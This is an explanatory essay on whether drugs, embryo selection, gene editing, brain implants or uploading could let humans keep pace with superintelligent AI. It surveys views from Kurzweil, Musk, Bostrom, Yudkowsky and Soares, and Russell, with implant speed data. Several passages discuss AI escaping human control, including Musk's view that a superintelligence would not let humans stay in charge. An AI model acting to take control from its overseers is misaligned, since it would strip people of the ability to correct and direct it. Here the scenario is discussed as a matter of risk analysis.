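# Why Bostrom, Russell and other AI-risk thinkers doubt that enhanced humans can keep pace with AI

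## The hope of keeping up with AI, and who doubts it

Some technologists hope that people can keep pace with superintelligent AI by improving their own brains. The proposed methods include drugs, gene selection, computer chips in the skull and even software copies of whole minds. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Few people doubt that human minds could become somewhat better, but there is disagreement about whether they could improve soon enough and far enough to matter much beside such a machine. One prominent critic asks instead whether a world that made the improvement necessary would be a good one.

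### From Kurzweil's forecast to Musk's defence

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, welcomes the prospect. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and its sequel *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts human-level AI by 2029 and a "singularity" around 2045. By then, he expects people to have greatly expanded their intelligence by merging with AI, which means joining brains and AI hardware so closely that they act as one mind. He expects microscopic robots to enter the brain through its blood vessels and connect the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to computers in the cloud. In his view, AI never becomes a rival to humans because it becomes part of them, much as people already rely on their phones for memory.

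Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, came to the same remedy out of fear. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* quotes his August 2014 tweet hoping that humans are "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that loads a computer's operating system at startup and then has nothing more to do. At a conference in 2016 Musk said that people living beside a vastly smarter AI would be like house cats, and that he would rather see them add a digital layer to their brains. He founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, the same year. By 2018 he was saying that humans must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI, as Axios reported in *Elon Musk* after interviewing him for its television programme.

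Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the same image. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, quotes a 2017 blog post in which Altman wrote that humanity could either serve as the bootloader for digital intelligence and then fade away, or "figure out what a successful merge looks like". Altman defines merging loosely. He has suggested that it might begin with people becoming close friends with a chatbot, and that in the "full-on-crazy version" people upload their brains to the cloud. Torres, a critic of the whole programme, notes that Altman has signed up with the company Nectome to have this done to his own brain when he dies. In May 2026 Altman described a more modest aim, tweeting that OpenAI wants to build tools that "augment and elevate people" and not entities that replace them.

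Silicon Valley now calls the end point "the Merge". Ashlee Vance's *The Merge*, a cover story for LIFE magazine, applies the term to Noland Arbaugh, a man paralysed from the neck down who in January 2024 became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. Vance writes of AI "fused right into his brain", which is a generous description. The implant's threads pick up electrical signals in the motor cortex, the region that directs movement, and Arbaugh uses them to move a cursor, play video games and send messages. This is an enormous gain for someone who had worked a screen with a stick held in his mouth. It brings him closer to what other people can do with a mouse, but that is still far from thinking alongside a superintelligence.

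### What Musk says in 2026

Musk is the person most people associate with the idea of keeping up with AI through implants, but his many recent remarks suggest he no longer believes in it.

In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), Musk guesses that AI may exceed the sum of human intelligence in around five years. Ingham (2026) reported the forecast on 24 July in *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*. After that, Musk says, AI will do everything better than people, "apart from being human, perhaps". He compares it to Stockfish, a chess program that would beat the champion Magnus Carlsen while running on a phone. He expects AI to become that strong at programming, where "there's just no way to compete", and then at everything else.

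When the interviewer asks whether humans will still be in control in ten years, Musk calls it unlikely and says it is hard to imagine chimpanzees in charge of people. He thinks it would be vain to suppose he could control an AI vastly smarter than he is. He hopes instead for a curious, truth-seeking AI, which he thinks will probably foster humanity. When the interviewer reminds him of an old podcast remark that people would be "the pet Labradors at the best", Musk replies that Labradors are pretty happy.

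A decade earlier, that picture was Musk's reason for wanting a digital layer in the brain. In the first eighty minutes of this conversation, which cover robots, tax, Mars and European politics, he does not mention Neuralink or implants. He does say "You can't beat them, join them", but only to explain why he builds AI himself after years of declining to. While remarking that AI has developed much as he expected, Musk also calls Kurzweil's predictions "remarkably accurate", but he does not mention the merger Kurzweil predicts.

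In 2014 Musk hoped that humans were not just a biological bootloader for superintelligence. *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that he recast this warning in October, saying that humanity's success could now involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, though he still worried about safety.

Later that month Musk spoke to his biographer Walter Isaacson on the podcast *The Builders*, and Huxiu published selections in Chinese as *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026). By its account, Musk thinks the demand that humans stay in charge is technically unworkable once machines think far faster than biology allows. In his view, a superintelligence would treat people roughly as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without bothering to rule them. Because the selections are translated and edited, their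 exact wording deserves little weight, but the substance matches what he told The Economist in English.

In his latest statement, on the *God Coded* podcast of 1 December, Musk went further and predicted that digital intelligence will surpass the combined intellect of humanity by several orders of magnitude, and that even a population of trillions could not compete with it (Radar Digital, *Elon Musk predicts humans will worship AI as a god*). He still saw a reason to preserve humanity as a possible safeguard in case digital systems prove vulnerable, but that backup role is far from parity with AI.

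One report from June goes against all this. The News International, in *Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities* (2026), says that Musk reportedly described the implants as a future source of "superhuman cybernetic abilities". The remarks spread on social media, but the newspaper found no public statement behind the most quoted part, a comparison with Christ's miracles. Even if the rest is genuine, "superhuman" only means better than ordinary people, and someone could easily be that and still be hopelessly behind a machine that outthinks trillions of ordinary people.

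Musk has not renounced merging, and Vance's story still presents him as believing that humans and machines will become one. But in his 2026 statements about how people will compare with a superintelligence, Musk does not claim that implants will let them keep up. He says they will be outclassed and probably not in control. The living defender to cite for the strong claim is Kurzweil, or Musk as he spoke in 2018.

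### The routes to a better brain

Cognitive enhancement is any change to a person's brain or genes meant to raise mental ability above its normal level. The simplest method is drugs, which act temporarily on a person's existing brain. Stimulants, for example, sharpen attention for a few hours.

Genetic routes mostly aim to enhance people who have not been born yet, and a person born from an embryo chosen today will not be doing AI research for twenty years or more. In embryo selection, parents having fertility treatment use a genetic prediction of a trait such as intelligence to choose which embryo to implant. Iterated embryo selection is a proposal to breed several generations of embryos in the laboratory before any child is born, so that the gains accumulate.

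A brain–computer interface (BCI) passes signals directly between a brain and a computer. It counts as an implant if it sits inside the skull. Musk's and Kurzweil's versions of merging with AI both depend on some kind of BCI, though the robots in Kurzweil's version are only a forecast.

The remaining route is whole brain emulation, also called uploading, which would produce a working software copy of a particular brain. Bostrom described the steps in an essay for The Conversation. Technicians would freeze a brain or vitrify it (turn it glassy without forming ice crystals), cut it into thin slices and scan them with an array of microscopes. Image-recognition software would trace the connections between the neurons. Programmers would combine that map with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the result on a large computer. Bostrom thinks this would take very sophisticated technology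 but no new theoretical breakthrough. He expects early attempts to produce a distorted "human-ish mind" well short of the person. He also thinks that before researchers got even that far, their findings would probably help AI engineers build machines on brain-like principles.

Emulation differs from the other routes because it destroys a brain and starts a program instead of improving a living person. Torres argues that uploaded minds, with no bodies and able to swap memories at will, would differ so much from biological humans that they would form a new species of "digital posthumans". Even if such minds kept up with AI, it would be debatable whether humans had kept up.

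### Three things "keeping pace" can mean

Keeping pace loosely means staying close enough to AI in ability and speed to compete with it or control it. The phrase combines equal ability, equal speed and retained control, but humans could lack any one of these and still have another.

Equal ability means that people can solve the problems and follow the reasoning that AI can. Equal speed means that they can do so in about the same time. A mathematician who could understand every line of a machine's proof but would need forty years to read it has the ability but is too slow to compete. An emulation of an ordinary person running a thousand times faster than a brain would get through a thousand years of thought in a year, but it would still think only as well as an ordinary person.

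Retained control means that people still decide what AI systems do and can stop them. This meaning matters most for safety, and its link to the other two is far from obvious, since shareholders can dismiss chief executives who understand the business much better than they do. Bostrom calls the task of ensuring that superintelligent agents are safe and beneficial the control problem, and working on it would be pointless if a less intelligent party could never shape what a more intelligent one does. Musk's comparison with chimpanzees is meant to suggest that a wide enough gap in intelligence determines who is in charge. But chimpanzees did not design humans or choose what humans would care about, while AI developers are at least trying to do both with AI systems.

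Enhanced humans who were cleverer than anyone alive today might work out how to make a superintelligence safe, even if they could never match it. So one can believe that humans have no hope of keeping up with AI and still want smarter humans, as many of the doubters do.

### The doubters and what each of them claims

Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) shaped the debate, argues from timing and physical limits. Biological enhancement takes at least a generation to show large effects, and machines may overtake humans before then. Even with unlimited time, he wrote for The Conversation, the limits of information processing in machines far exceed those of a biological cortex "however far enhanced". Enhancement would also make machines overtake humans sooner, because smarter humans would make faster progress in computer science. He still favours enhancement because he would rather have a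 more competent generation oversee the transition, even if it came somewhat earlier. His case does not depend on a confident date for AI. In the same essay he cited a survey in which researchers gave even odds of human-level machines by 2050, and warned that the true date could be much sooner or very much later.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would kill everyone. On the book's companion website, If Anyone Builds It, they answer "No" to the question *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* Their claim is limited to "unrestrained AI progress". They compare the task to building a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car, which they say is possible in principle, but nobody would manage it before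 the racing car was built, even with a head start of two to twenty years. They still want humanity to pursue enhancement, in the hope that smarter people might find a way out, but they reject it as a substitute for halting AI research.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, leaves open in *Human Compatible* (2019) whether merging with machines would work. He doubts that it would be a good future, because people who needed brain surgery to survive their own technology would have taken a wrong turn earlier. He is often wrongly listed among those who think enhancement cannot keep pace with AI. Spectacular results from Neuralink would be evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, but they would not answer Russell's objection.

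## Why genetic and other biological enhancement is slow

Bostrom thinks the human brain is far from its limit. In *Superintelligence* he calls humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" and says they hold that position only because they got there first. He expects genetics eventually to produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has yet lived, which he is willing to call a weak form of superintelligence. But he doubts that this will happen soon or that enhanced humans could ever match machines.

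### What food and drugs can do

Better nutrition helps most where diets are worst. Severe iodine deficiency lowers a child's IQ by about 12.5 points on average, and iodised salt prevents it for a few cents per person a year. (IQ tests are scaled so that the average is 100 and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115.) But such gains stop once the underlying problem is mostly fixed. In *SRG 4*, an online reading group's discussion of this part of Bostrom's book, one participant roughly estimated that falling lead exposure raised American teenagers' IQ by perhaps 5 points between the late 1970s and the early 1990s, and by little since, because most of the lead had gone by then.

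Drugs can act on healthy adults immediately, but Bostrom expects little from them. He puts the typical claimed gain at 10–20% on tests of abilities such as memory and attention, and he doubts that it lasts or carries over to real work. His main reason is that if a simple chemical change made healthy brains work much better, evolution would probably have produced it already. The exceptions would be changes whose drawbacks were too great for our ancestors, such as making the brain burn more sugar, which people with plenty of food could now tolerate. Even so, he finds it implausible that any drug could make a healthy person dramatically more intelligent, because so much depends on how the brain develops before birth.

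### The arithmetic of choosing an embryo

Genetic selection acts before that assembly begins. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much it could add. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually gives a couple several embryos, which differ from one another as siblings do. The expected gain in IQ points from implanting the one with the best prediction, compared with picking at random, is roughly:

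gain ≈ i(n) × r × 7.5

Here i(n) is the expected value of the highest of n random draws from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation r between embryos' predicted and true genetic values ranges from 0 for a useless predictor to 1 for a perfect one.

The 7.5 is the standard deviation of that genetic value among one couple's embryos. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 across the population, so its variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is 225. Common genetic variants whose effects simply add up account for at most half of this variance, about 112. Half of that occurs between siblings, which leaves about 56, and the square root of 56 is about 7.5.

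| Embryos to choose from | i(n) | Gain if r = 1 | Gain if r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 9.7 |

The figures for perfect prediction match the ones Shulman and Bostrom give for 2, 10, 100 and 1,000 embryos. Going from ten embryos to a thousand only about doubles the gain, because each improvement requires a rarer embryo. But a predictor that explained an eighth of the variation in IQ, instead of the half that a perfect predictor would explain, would still give half the gain.

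Repeating the selection over several generations helps much more. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that choosing the best of ten embryos adds about 11.5 IQ points in one round, less than 65 in five rounds and less than 130 in ten. They expect diminishing returns to reduce the gains from repeated rounds. But five ordinary human generations take a century or more.

Even a single round of embryo selection takes decades to have an effect. A child from an embryo chosen in 2027 will turn 25 in about 2052. In 2014 Bostrom allowed five to ten years for researchers to gather enough genetic data, ten for the practice to catch on, and 20 to 25 for the children to grow up and become productive. Those figures add up to a date between 2049 and 2059, so he expected no significant effect on society before mid-century.

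### What parents can buy in 2026

Data gathering has advanced far enough for companies to sell the results. Michigan Public's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) describes two of them, Herasight in North Carolina and Nucleus Genomics in New York. Both use polygenic scores, which add up the tiny effects of many genetic variants. Nucleus offers to predict intelligence and screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (2026).

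A genetic score can predict well among strangers for reasons that don't help in choosing between siblings. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that some early scores partly picked up genes that happen to be common in well-off families or ethnic groups. Embryos from the same parents share that background, so a fair test checks whether the sibling with the higher score does better.

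Emily Merchant, in a UC Davis article, says that the latest genetic score for schooling accounts for about 15% of the variance in education among unrelated white Americans, but only about 5% among siblings and almost none among people of colour. Since gains from selection follow the square root of the variance explained, a fall from 15% to 5% would cut them by roughly 40%. Scores for intelligence might have the same problem. According to *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs*, cognitive and educational traits show both the strongest genetic predictions and the strongest family-level effects.

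In *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, Herasight's researchers report a much better result for intelligence. Their polygenic score explains 16.4% of the variance in a reasoning test in UK Biobank, a large British research database, compared with about 11% for the best earlier scores for cognitive ability. Among sibling pairs, the new score kept about 88% of its predictive strength. After correcting for the unreliability of short tests, the researchers estimate that a sibling whose polygenic score is one standard deviation higher will average about 0.45 standard deviations more general ability, or nearly 7 IQ points.

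Siblings' scores vary only about 0.7 times as much as strangers' scores, so this corresponds to an r of about 0.64. The best of ten embryos would then gain about 7 points, and the best of five between 5 and 6. Outsiders cannot fully check the score because the company keeps part of how it is calculated secret, but the researchers say a predictor built from public data supports the same conclusions.

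Nucleus advertises a bigger number. Its model projects a 14.3-point difference among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. That appears to be the gap between the lowest and highest embryos, which would put the best one only about 7 points above the average. The two companies' claims would then roughly agree, and both are well short of the 11.5 points that a perfect predictor would give.

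Real patients would gain less. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis by the independent researcher Gwern Branwen, notes that a typical IVF cycle yields about five embryos and that the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. With the best polygenic score available in 2016, the expected gain from choosing among ten embryos would have been about 3 IQ points without these losses. When Branwen modelled the losses in two real groups of patients, the expected gain fell to 0.39 points in one and 0.68 in the other. Scores have improved since then, but patients still lose embryos in these ways.

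Susan Klugman, a former president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, told Michigan Public that polygenic scores for embryos are "not yet ready for prime time", especially for complicated traits like IQ. According to Branwen, the first baby selected using such scores was born in 2020, so nobody can compare a prediction with an adult's actual abilities until around 2040.

Widespread adoption, the next stage, has barely begun. The companies say they have scored embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, leading to dozens or possibly hundreds of babies. The service can cost as much as $50,000, plus thousands more for IVF. Shulman and Bostrom judged that choosing the best of ten embryos would have a negligible effect on society over one generation if only 0.25% of parents did it. Even that rate would mean about 9,000 babies a year in the United States.

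Demand could grow quickly, though. Dolan (2026), in *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly*, reports a study in which 61% of people were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. When 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. In a 2004 poll that Bostrom cites, 28% of Americans approved of selecting embryos for "strength or intelligence", but the two surveys' questions differ too much to show a trend. Bostrom also points out that the share of Americans who said they would use IVF themselves rose from 18% to 53% after the first IVF baby was born in 1978.

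Still, more people like the idea than will go through IVF for it, and Branwen doubts that IVF will ever account for more than about a tenth of American births. Regulators may also restrict embryo selection. Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, expects its use to spread because parents want desirable traits, and urges policymakers to consider banning it. If the practice takes ten years from now to catch on, the delay Bostrom assumed, the first large group of selected children will reach working age between about 2056 and 2061.

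### Could biology speed up?

The number of embryos limits the gains from embryo selection more than anything else, and laboratories may be able to increase that number. Researchers have turned mouse stem cells into eggs and sperm that produced fertile offspring. If the same worked in humans, a couple could choose among hundreds of embryos. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection to have significant but not drastic effects over fifty years. They thought this technology could make those effects very large.

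Branwen suggests that embryo selection could add one to two standard deviations in practice, or 15 to 30 IQ points. The upper end looks too high, since even selecting the best of a thousand embryos with perfect prediction would add only 24 points. But a gain of 15 points would still be a big change for a family, and for a country if enough families did it.

It is hard to say when this will be possible. In 2008 the Hinxton Group, a consortium of scientists and ethicists, expected researchers to make human eggs and sperm from stem cells within ten years. A few years later Katsuhiko Hayashi, a leading researcher on the technique, said that using it in humans might be "10 or even 50 years" away. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight calls the technology a priority but still describes it as something to come.

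Iterated embryo selection depends on the same breakthrough. Carl Shulman first described it in its current form in 2009, according to the EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*. Technicians would select the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and repeat. Bostrom allows up to six months for the cells to mature in each round, so ten rounds could take about five years, whereas ten ordinary human generations take two or three centuries. A laboratory would need to complete the whole process only once, because the resulting cell lines could supply large numbers of embryos.

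The projected gains are so large that no one can say what the resulting minds would be like. On a standard bell curve, a person 130 IQ points above average would be too rare to have occurred even once among everyone who has ever lived. The children would also be less closely related to the parents who raised them, which Bostrom expects would put many people off. Branwen guesses that developing the first such embryos might cost between $1 million and $100 million and may not be feasible for decades. He compares it to human cloning, which was widely expected long ago but, as far as anyone knows, has never happened.

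Suppose, very generously, that the whole procedure worked in 2030 and nobody required the decade of safety testing that Bostrom thinks normal for such methods. Ten rounds would last until 2035, and the first children would turn 25 around 2060. Faster laboratory work could shorten the rounds, but the children would take just as long to grow up.

Childhood would also slow the most ambitious form of biological enhancement, in which enhanced people design still more enhanced people. The philosopher David Pearce imagines this in *The Biointelligence Explosion* as a biological counterpart to self-improving AI, but he concedes that the genetic part would be "a comparatively slow process". Each generation of designers would have to grow up and learn genetics before it could improve on the last, so each cycle would take about 25 years. Advances in AI might speed up the biology, but they would also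 bring superintelligence closer.

Editing the genes of living adults would avoid the wait. A treatment that added 30 IQ points within a year would defeat the argument from delay, though not the argument that machines have a higher ceiling. But editing adults' genes is much harder than choosing an embryo. Bostrom points out that the new genes would have to reach many brain cells and could only adjust a structure that had already formed. Intelligence also depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects, so a treatment would need to make many edits safely. Researchers do not know whether most of these variants cause differences in intelligence or are only correlated with them. Anomaly says that making many edits at once "may be quite a few years away", and editing embryos is easier than editing adults because embryos have only a handful of cells.

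### Smarter people for other purposes

Bostrom still wants enhancement, even though he thinks smarter people would build superintelligence sooner. To him, the arrival date matters less than how much work people have done by then on controlling it, and how capable they are. If enhancement sped up all research equally, people would have done just as much of that work by the time superintelligence arrived. He suspects enhancement would help safety research more than AI development, because developers can learn by trial and error, whereas controlling a superintelligence requires foresight about something nobody has seen. He also thinks a more capable society would be more likely to notice the danger. His argument about foresight looks weaker than it did in 2014, since much of today's safety research consists of experiments on existing AI models.

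The delay is a bigger problem for him. If Musk's guess of about five years is right, a child from an embryo chosen in 2027 will be about four when AI exceeds the sum of human intelligence. Even in 2050, the even-odds date for human-level AI in the survey Bostrom cited, the same child would be just out of university. On either date, the first selected children would be too young to hasten or oversee the transition. They could help only if superintelligence took until the second half of the century. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom also proposed raising collective intelligence and wisdom through better institutions, which would not require waiting a generation.

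Besides taking time, the embryo selection on sale today would add very few exceptional people. Suppose it does add 7 IQ points to children who would otherwise have averaged 100. About six in every thousand would then have an IQ above 145, instead of one or two. That is roughly a fourfold increase, but the same bell curve implies that the United States already has more than 400,000 such people, and a few hundred selected babies would add one or two more.

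Shulman and Bostrom thought that people born through iterated embryo selection could dominate the ranks of elite scientists even if only 0.25% of parents used it. An AI safety effort that needed a few extraordinary researchers could therefore succeed without mass adoption, if it could wait until about 2060.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose stopping AI research to give human augmentation time to develop, and on the If Anyone Builds It site they describe it as still in its infancy. Their plan does not require enhanced humans to keep pace with AI, but even on the generous timetable above, governments would have to halt AI research for at least 25 years to get any help from embryos selected now, and closer to 35 for iterated selection. A treatment for adults would shorten the wait considerably, so it is the most valuable kind of enhancement for this plan, but it is also the least developed. A five-year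 pause might be long enough to begin testing such a treatment, but children selected as embryos at the start would not yet be in school when the pause ended.

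## Why a brain implant may not make people think faster

A brain implant avoids the long delay of genetic enhancement, because a surgeon can fit one to an adult researcher in a day. In chapter 2 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom accepts that engineers can connect brains to computers. His main doubt is whether the connection would give healthy people much that they can't already get from a screen and keyboard.

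### From the operating table to the whole brain

Bostrom starts with the risks of surgery. Electrodes can cause infections and bleeding or shift out of place, and they may also impair thinking. He cites a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group on verbal fluency, selective attention, colour naming and verbal memory. A paralysed person might reasonably accept such risks, but a healthy person would want a very large gain in return.

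This part of his case has weakened since 2014. Neuralink reported no serious adverse events among its 21 trial participants, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants* in January 2026. With so few people, the true rate of such events could still be as high as about 13%. Implants also seem to be lasting longer. Paradromics (2026), a rival company in Texas, announced more than four years of stable recording in two sheep. Some systems need no surgery. Meta AI's *From Brain Waves to Words* describes a decoder that reconstructs the sentences people are typing, though people who can type can already enter those sentences into a computer without it.

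Bostrom also argues that enhancement is harder than therapy. A paralysed person's motor cortex still produces commands to move, and an implant gives those commands a new route out. A healthy person has no broken connection to replace, so the device would have to supply something the brain never had.

One possible benefit of a brain implant is faster access to information, but Bostrom thinks the eyes already provide it. He writes that "we do not need to plug a fiber optic cable into our brains" to use the internet. The retina sends nearly 10 million bits per second to the visual cortex, which is highly adapted to making sense of them.

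Measurements of reading support him. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gives a reading rate of 28 to 45 bits per second, above which comprehension suffers. The retina sends more than 200,000 times even the higher figure. The two rates measure different things, since most of the retina's signal describes light and shape, not the meaning of words. Still, the optic nerve already delivers a difficult page faster than the reader can understand it, and an implant that added a second connection would only deliver more text to the same brain.

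Bostrom argues that sending more data into the brain would do little for thinking or learning unless engineers also upgraded the parts of the brain that interpret it. Because those parts make up almost the whole brain, the device would have to be a "whole brain prosthesis", which he regards as another name for human-level AI. He adds that anyone who could build one would not need neurosurgery, since the AI could run on a computer outside the body.

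This last step overlooks devices that could improve a single ability, doing more than a better cable but less than a replacement for the whole brain. Working memory, for example, holds only a handful of items at once. A chip that enlarged it might help a mathematician follow a longer argument, even though the chip would fall far short of human-level AI. For a while, a person with several such chips could outperform both ordinary people and the best machines.

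That advantage would last only as long as the machines needed the biological part. A 2017 article in The Conversation about Musk's plan warned that as the technology improves, there may be less reason to include humans. The order of events so far also favours Bostrom's view, because software that reasons in ordinary language is already widely used, while no implant has enlarged a healthy person's working memory.

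### Why knowledge is hard to download

Bostrom points out that brains, unlike computers, don't share a standard format for exchanging data. Which neurons come to represent a concept depends on a person's experience, genes and chance events in the brain's development, and a single thought probably involves large, overlapping regions. If a machine copied the activity behind one person's idea of a mortgage into someone else's brain, the second person would probably not think of a mortgage. People solve this problem by putting thoughts into words, which each listener interprets in their own way. A device that bypassed language would have to translate one brain's patterns of activity into another's, and Bostrom suspects that building such a translator would require human-level AI.

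Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument on the If Anyone Builds It site. Screens already deliver information from the internet in a form the brain can process. To improve on reading, an implant would have to fit new knowledge into a person's existing beliefs and skills, and scientists are far from working out the "data format" of thought. They don't call this impossible, but they worry that AI researchers might borrow ideas from a half-deciphered format and build better machines before biologists finish deciphering it.

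They also think keyboards, mice and steering wheels are hard to beat for sending information out of the brain. Even a very successful implant, they believe, would leave people far behind AI. Someone who could run ten computers by thought might face an AI that runs a million and works ten thousand times faster.

Physical skills would also be difficult to transfer through an implant. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) considers copying a pattern of brain activity from one pianist to another. The pattern would have to suit the second pianist's hands, muscles, senses and way of correcting mistakes. Jiang doubts that stimulating the brain could replace practice, though it might speed it up. Jiang leaves open whether facts and abstract concepts could be transferred, and these would matter more than piano playing in a contest with AI.

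### Russell's case that the brain can adapt

Russell offers a good reply to the argument about data formats. In *The Not-So-Great AI Debate*, the sixth chapter of *Human Compatible*, he considers several quick answers to the danger from AI, including merging with it, and names two technical obstacles to merging. The first is that engineers must attach a device to brain tissue, power it and connect it to the outside world. The second is that neuroscientists understand almost nothing about how the brain produces higher thought, so nobody knows where to connect the device or what it should compute.

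Russell is "not completely convinced" that these obstacles cannot be overcome. Electronics that attach to neurons are quickly getting smaller and using less power. He mentions "neural dust", sensors that were still about a cubic millimetre in size in 2018, and suggests that "neural grit" would be a more accurate name.

Russell thinks researchers may find ways to give the brain extra memory, or links to computers and even to other brains, "without ever really understanding how any of it works". He reasons from robot arms and cochlear implants. The brain quickly learned to move a robot arm as the person wanted and to turn a cochlear implant's output into intelligible sound. Scientists had thought they would first have to decipher the brain's code for moving an arm and explain how the cochlea, the sound-sensing part of the inner ear, analyses sound, but the brain's ability to learn made this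 unnecessary.

If he is right, implants can become useful before anyone works out how the brain encodes thoughts. But his examples show only that the brain can learn to use a new channel, not that it can think faster. A cochlear implant gives a deaf person access to speech that most people already hear. A robot arm lets its user pick up a cup but doesn't improve their planning.

Bostrom had considered this kind of adaptation in 2014. If the brain can learn to interpret an unfamiliar stream of signals, he suggested, it could do so without an operation, from signals shown to the eyes as a pattern or played to the ears as sound.

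His reply is weaker against Russell's suggestion of extra memory. A notebook can store more than anyone remembers, but its owner still has to look things up and hold them in mind. An implant that the brain treated as its own working memory could improve thinking itself. But Russell's evidence comes from hearing and movement, and the brain may not learn to use a memory chip in the same way.

None of this affects Russell's objection that needing "brain surgery merely to survive" would suggest an earlier mistake. He objects to the need for the operation, so he could consistently welcome an implant that someone chose for its own sake.

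Musk could agree that humanity had made a mistake and still want the implant, because the danger would remain. Russell proposes avoiding the situation by designing AI differently, which is the subject of much of his book.

### How fast current implants are

Neuralink measures its users' speed with a game called Webgrid, in which they move a cursor to a target square and click. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Picking one of the 1,225 squares on a 35-by-35 grid therefore conveys about 10.3 bits.

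In autumn 2026 a Neuralink participant reached 11.32 bits per second, according to SecurityLab's *Рекорд мозга* (2026). On the grid used in the test, this would mean slightly more than one correct choice per second. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) puts ordinary mouse use at 8 to 10 bits per second, so the participant is faster than most able-bodied people using a mouse. The best score by a Neuralink employee is 17.1 bits per second, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*.

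Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant* describes a 2017 Stanford implant trial in which the fastest of three participants reached 3.7 bits per second. Arbaugh reached almost 10 in 2024, but the record has risen only slightly since then. Neuralink's latest improvement may matter more for everyday use. The company trained a model on over 50,000 hours of brain recordings, and some users now spend about ten minutes a week recalibrating the system instead of ten minutes a day.

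Other implants produce language. A participant in the BrainGate research programme typed 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute with a word error rate of 1.6%, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. That is roughly 2 bits per second, because English is predictable enough that each letter carries only about one bit. Constantin (2026) reports in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* that a man with a paralysing nerve disease has used a speech implant independently for two years and works full time. *Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere* cites an estimate that natural speech carries about 39 bits per second across 17 languages.

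Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports a rate of more than 200 bits per second, over 20 times Neuralink's initial performance. The company's researchers played sequences of tones to sheep and used recordings from the auditory cortex to work out which tones the animals had heard. The sheep did not choose the tones, so the rate measures how much the implant can read from a brain, not how fast an animal or a person can decide what to communicate.

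| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Typing with the BrainGate implant | about 2 |
| Fastest participant in the 2017 Stanford trial | 3.7 |
| Ordinary mouse use | 8–10 |
| Neuralink's record, 2026 | 11.32 |
| Best score by a Neuralink employee | 17.1 |
| Reading | 28–45 |
| Natural speech | about 39 |
| Tones decoded from a sheep's brain | over 200 |

These rates come from different tasks, so small differences between them mean little. But the implant was slower than ordinary speech in every test where a person chose what to communicate.

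### Is output the real bottleneck?

Bostrom's argument about the retina concerns input. Musk has put more weight on output, where the body seems much slower. If people think faster than they can type or speak, a direct connection could let them communicate faster. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's 2024 *Transcript for Elon Musk*, Musk predicted rates of 100 and then 1,000 bits per second, and perhaps a megabit (a million bits) per second within five years. To reach a megabit per second by 2029, Neuralink would need a rate about 88,000 times its current record.

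Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that the slowness lies deeper. They estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, while the senses gather about a billion. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* explains both figures. The 10 is an average over tasks such as typing, speaking, solving a Rubik's cube and memorising digits. The billion is based on the 6 million cones (light-sensitive cells) in one eye, which each put out about 270 bits per second, or about 1.6 billion in total. Bostrom's figure of 10 million is lower because it counts the signals that leave the eye, after the retina has compressed them.

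Memorising digits is the hardest of these to reconcile with Musk's view. In memory contests, people study the digits first and write them down later, so slow writing can't explain why they take in so few per second. Reading is also slow, even though it involves no output. Zheng and Meister use the term "the Musk illusion" for the feeling that the mind could do far more with a faster means of output. Meister told Scientific American that the brain is "incredibly slow when it comes to making decisions".

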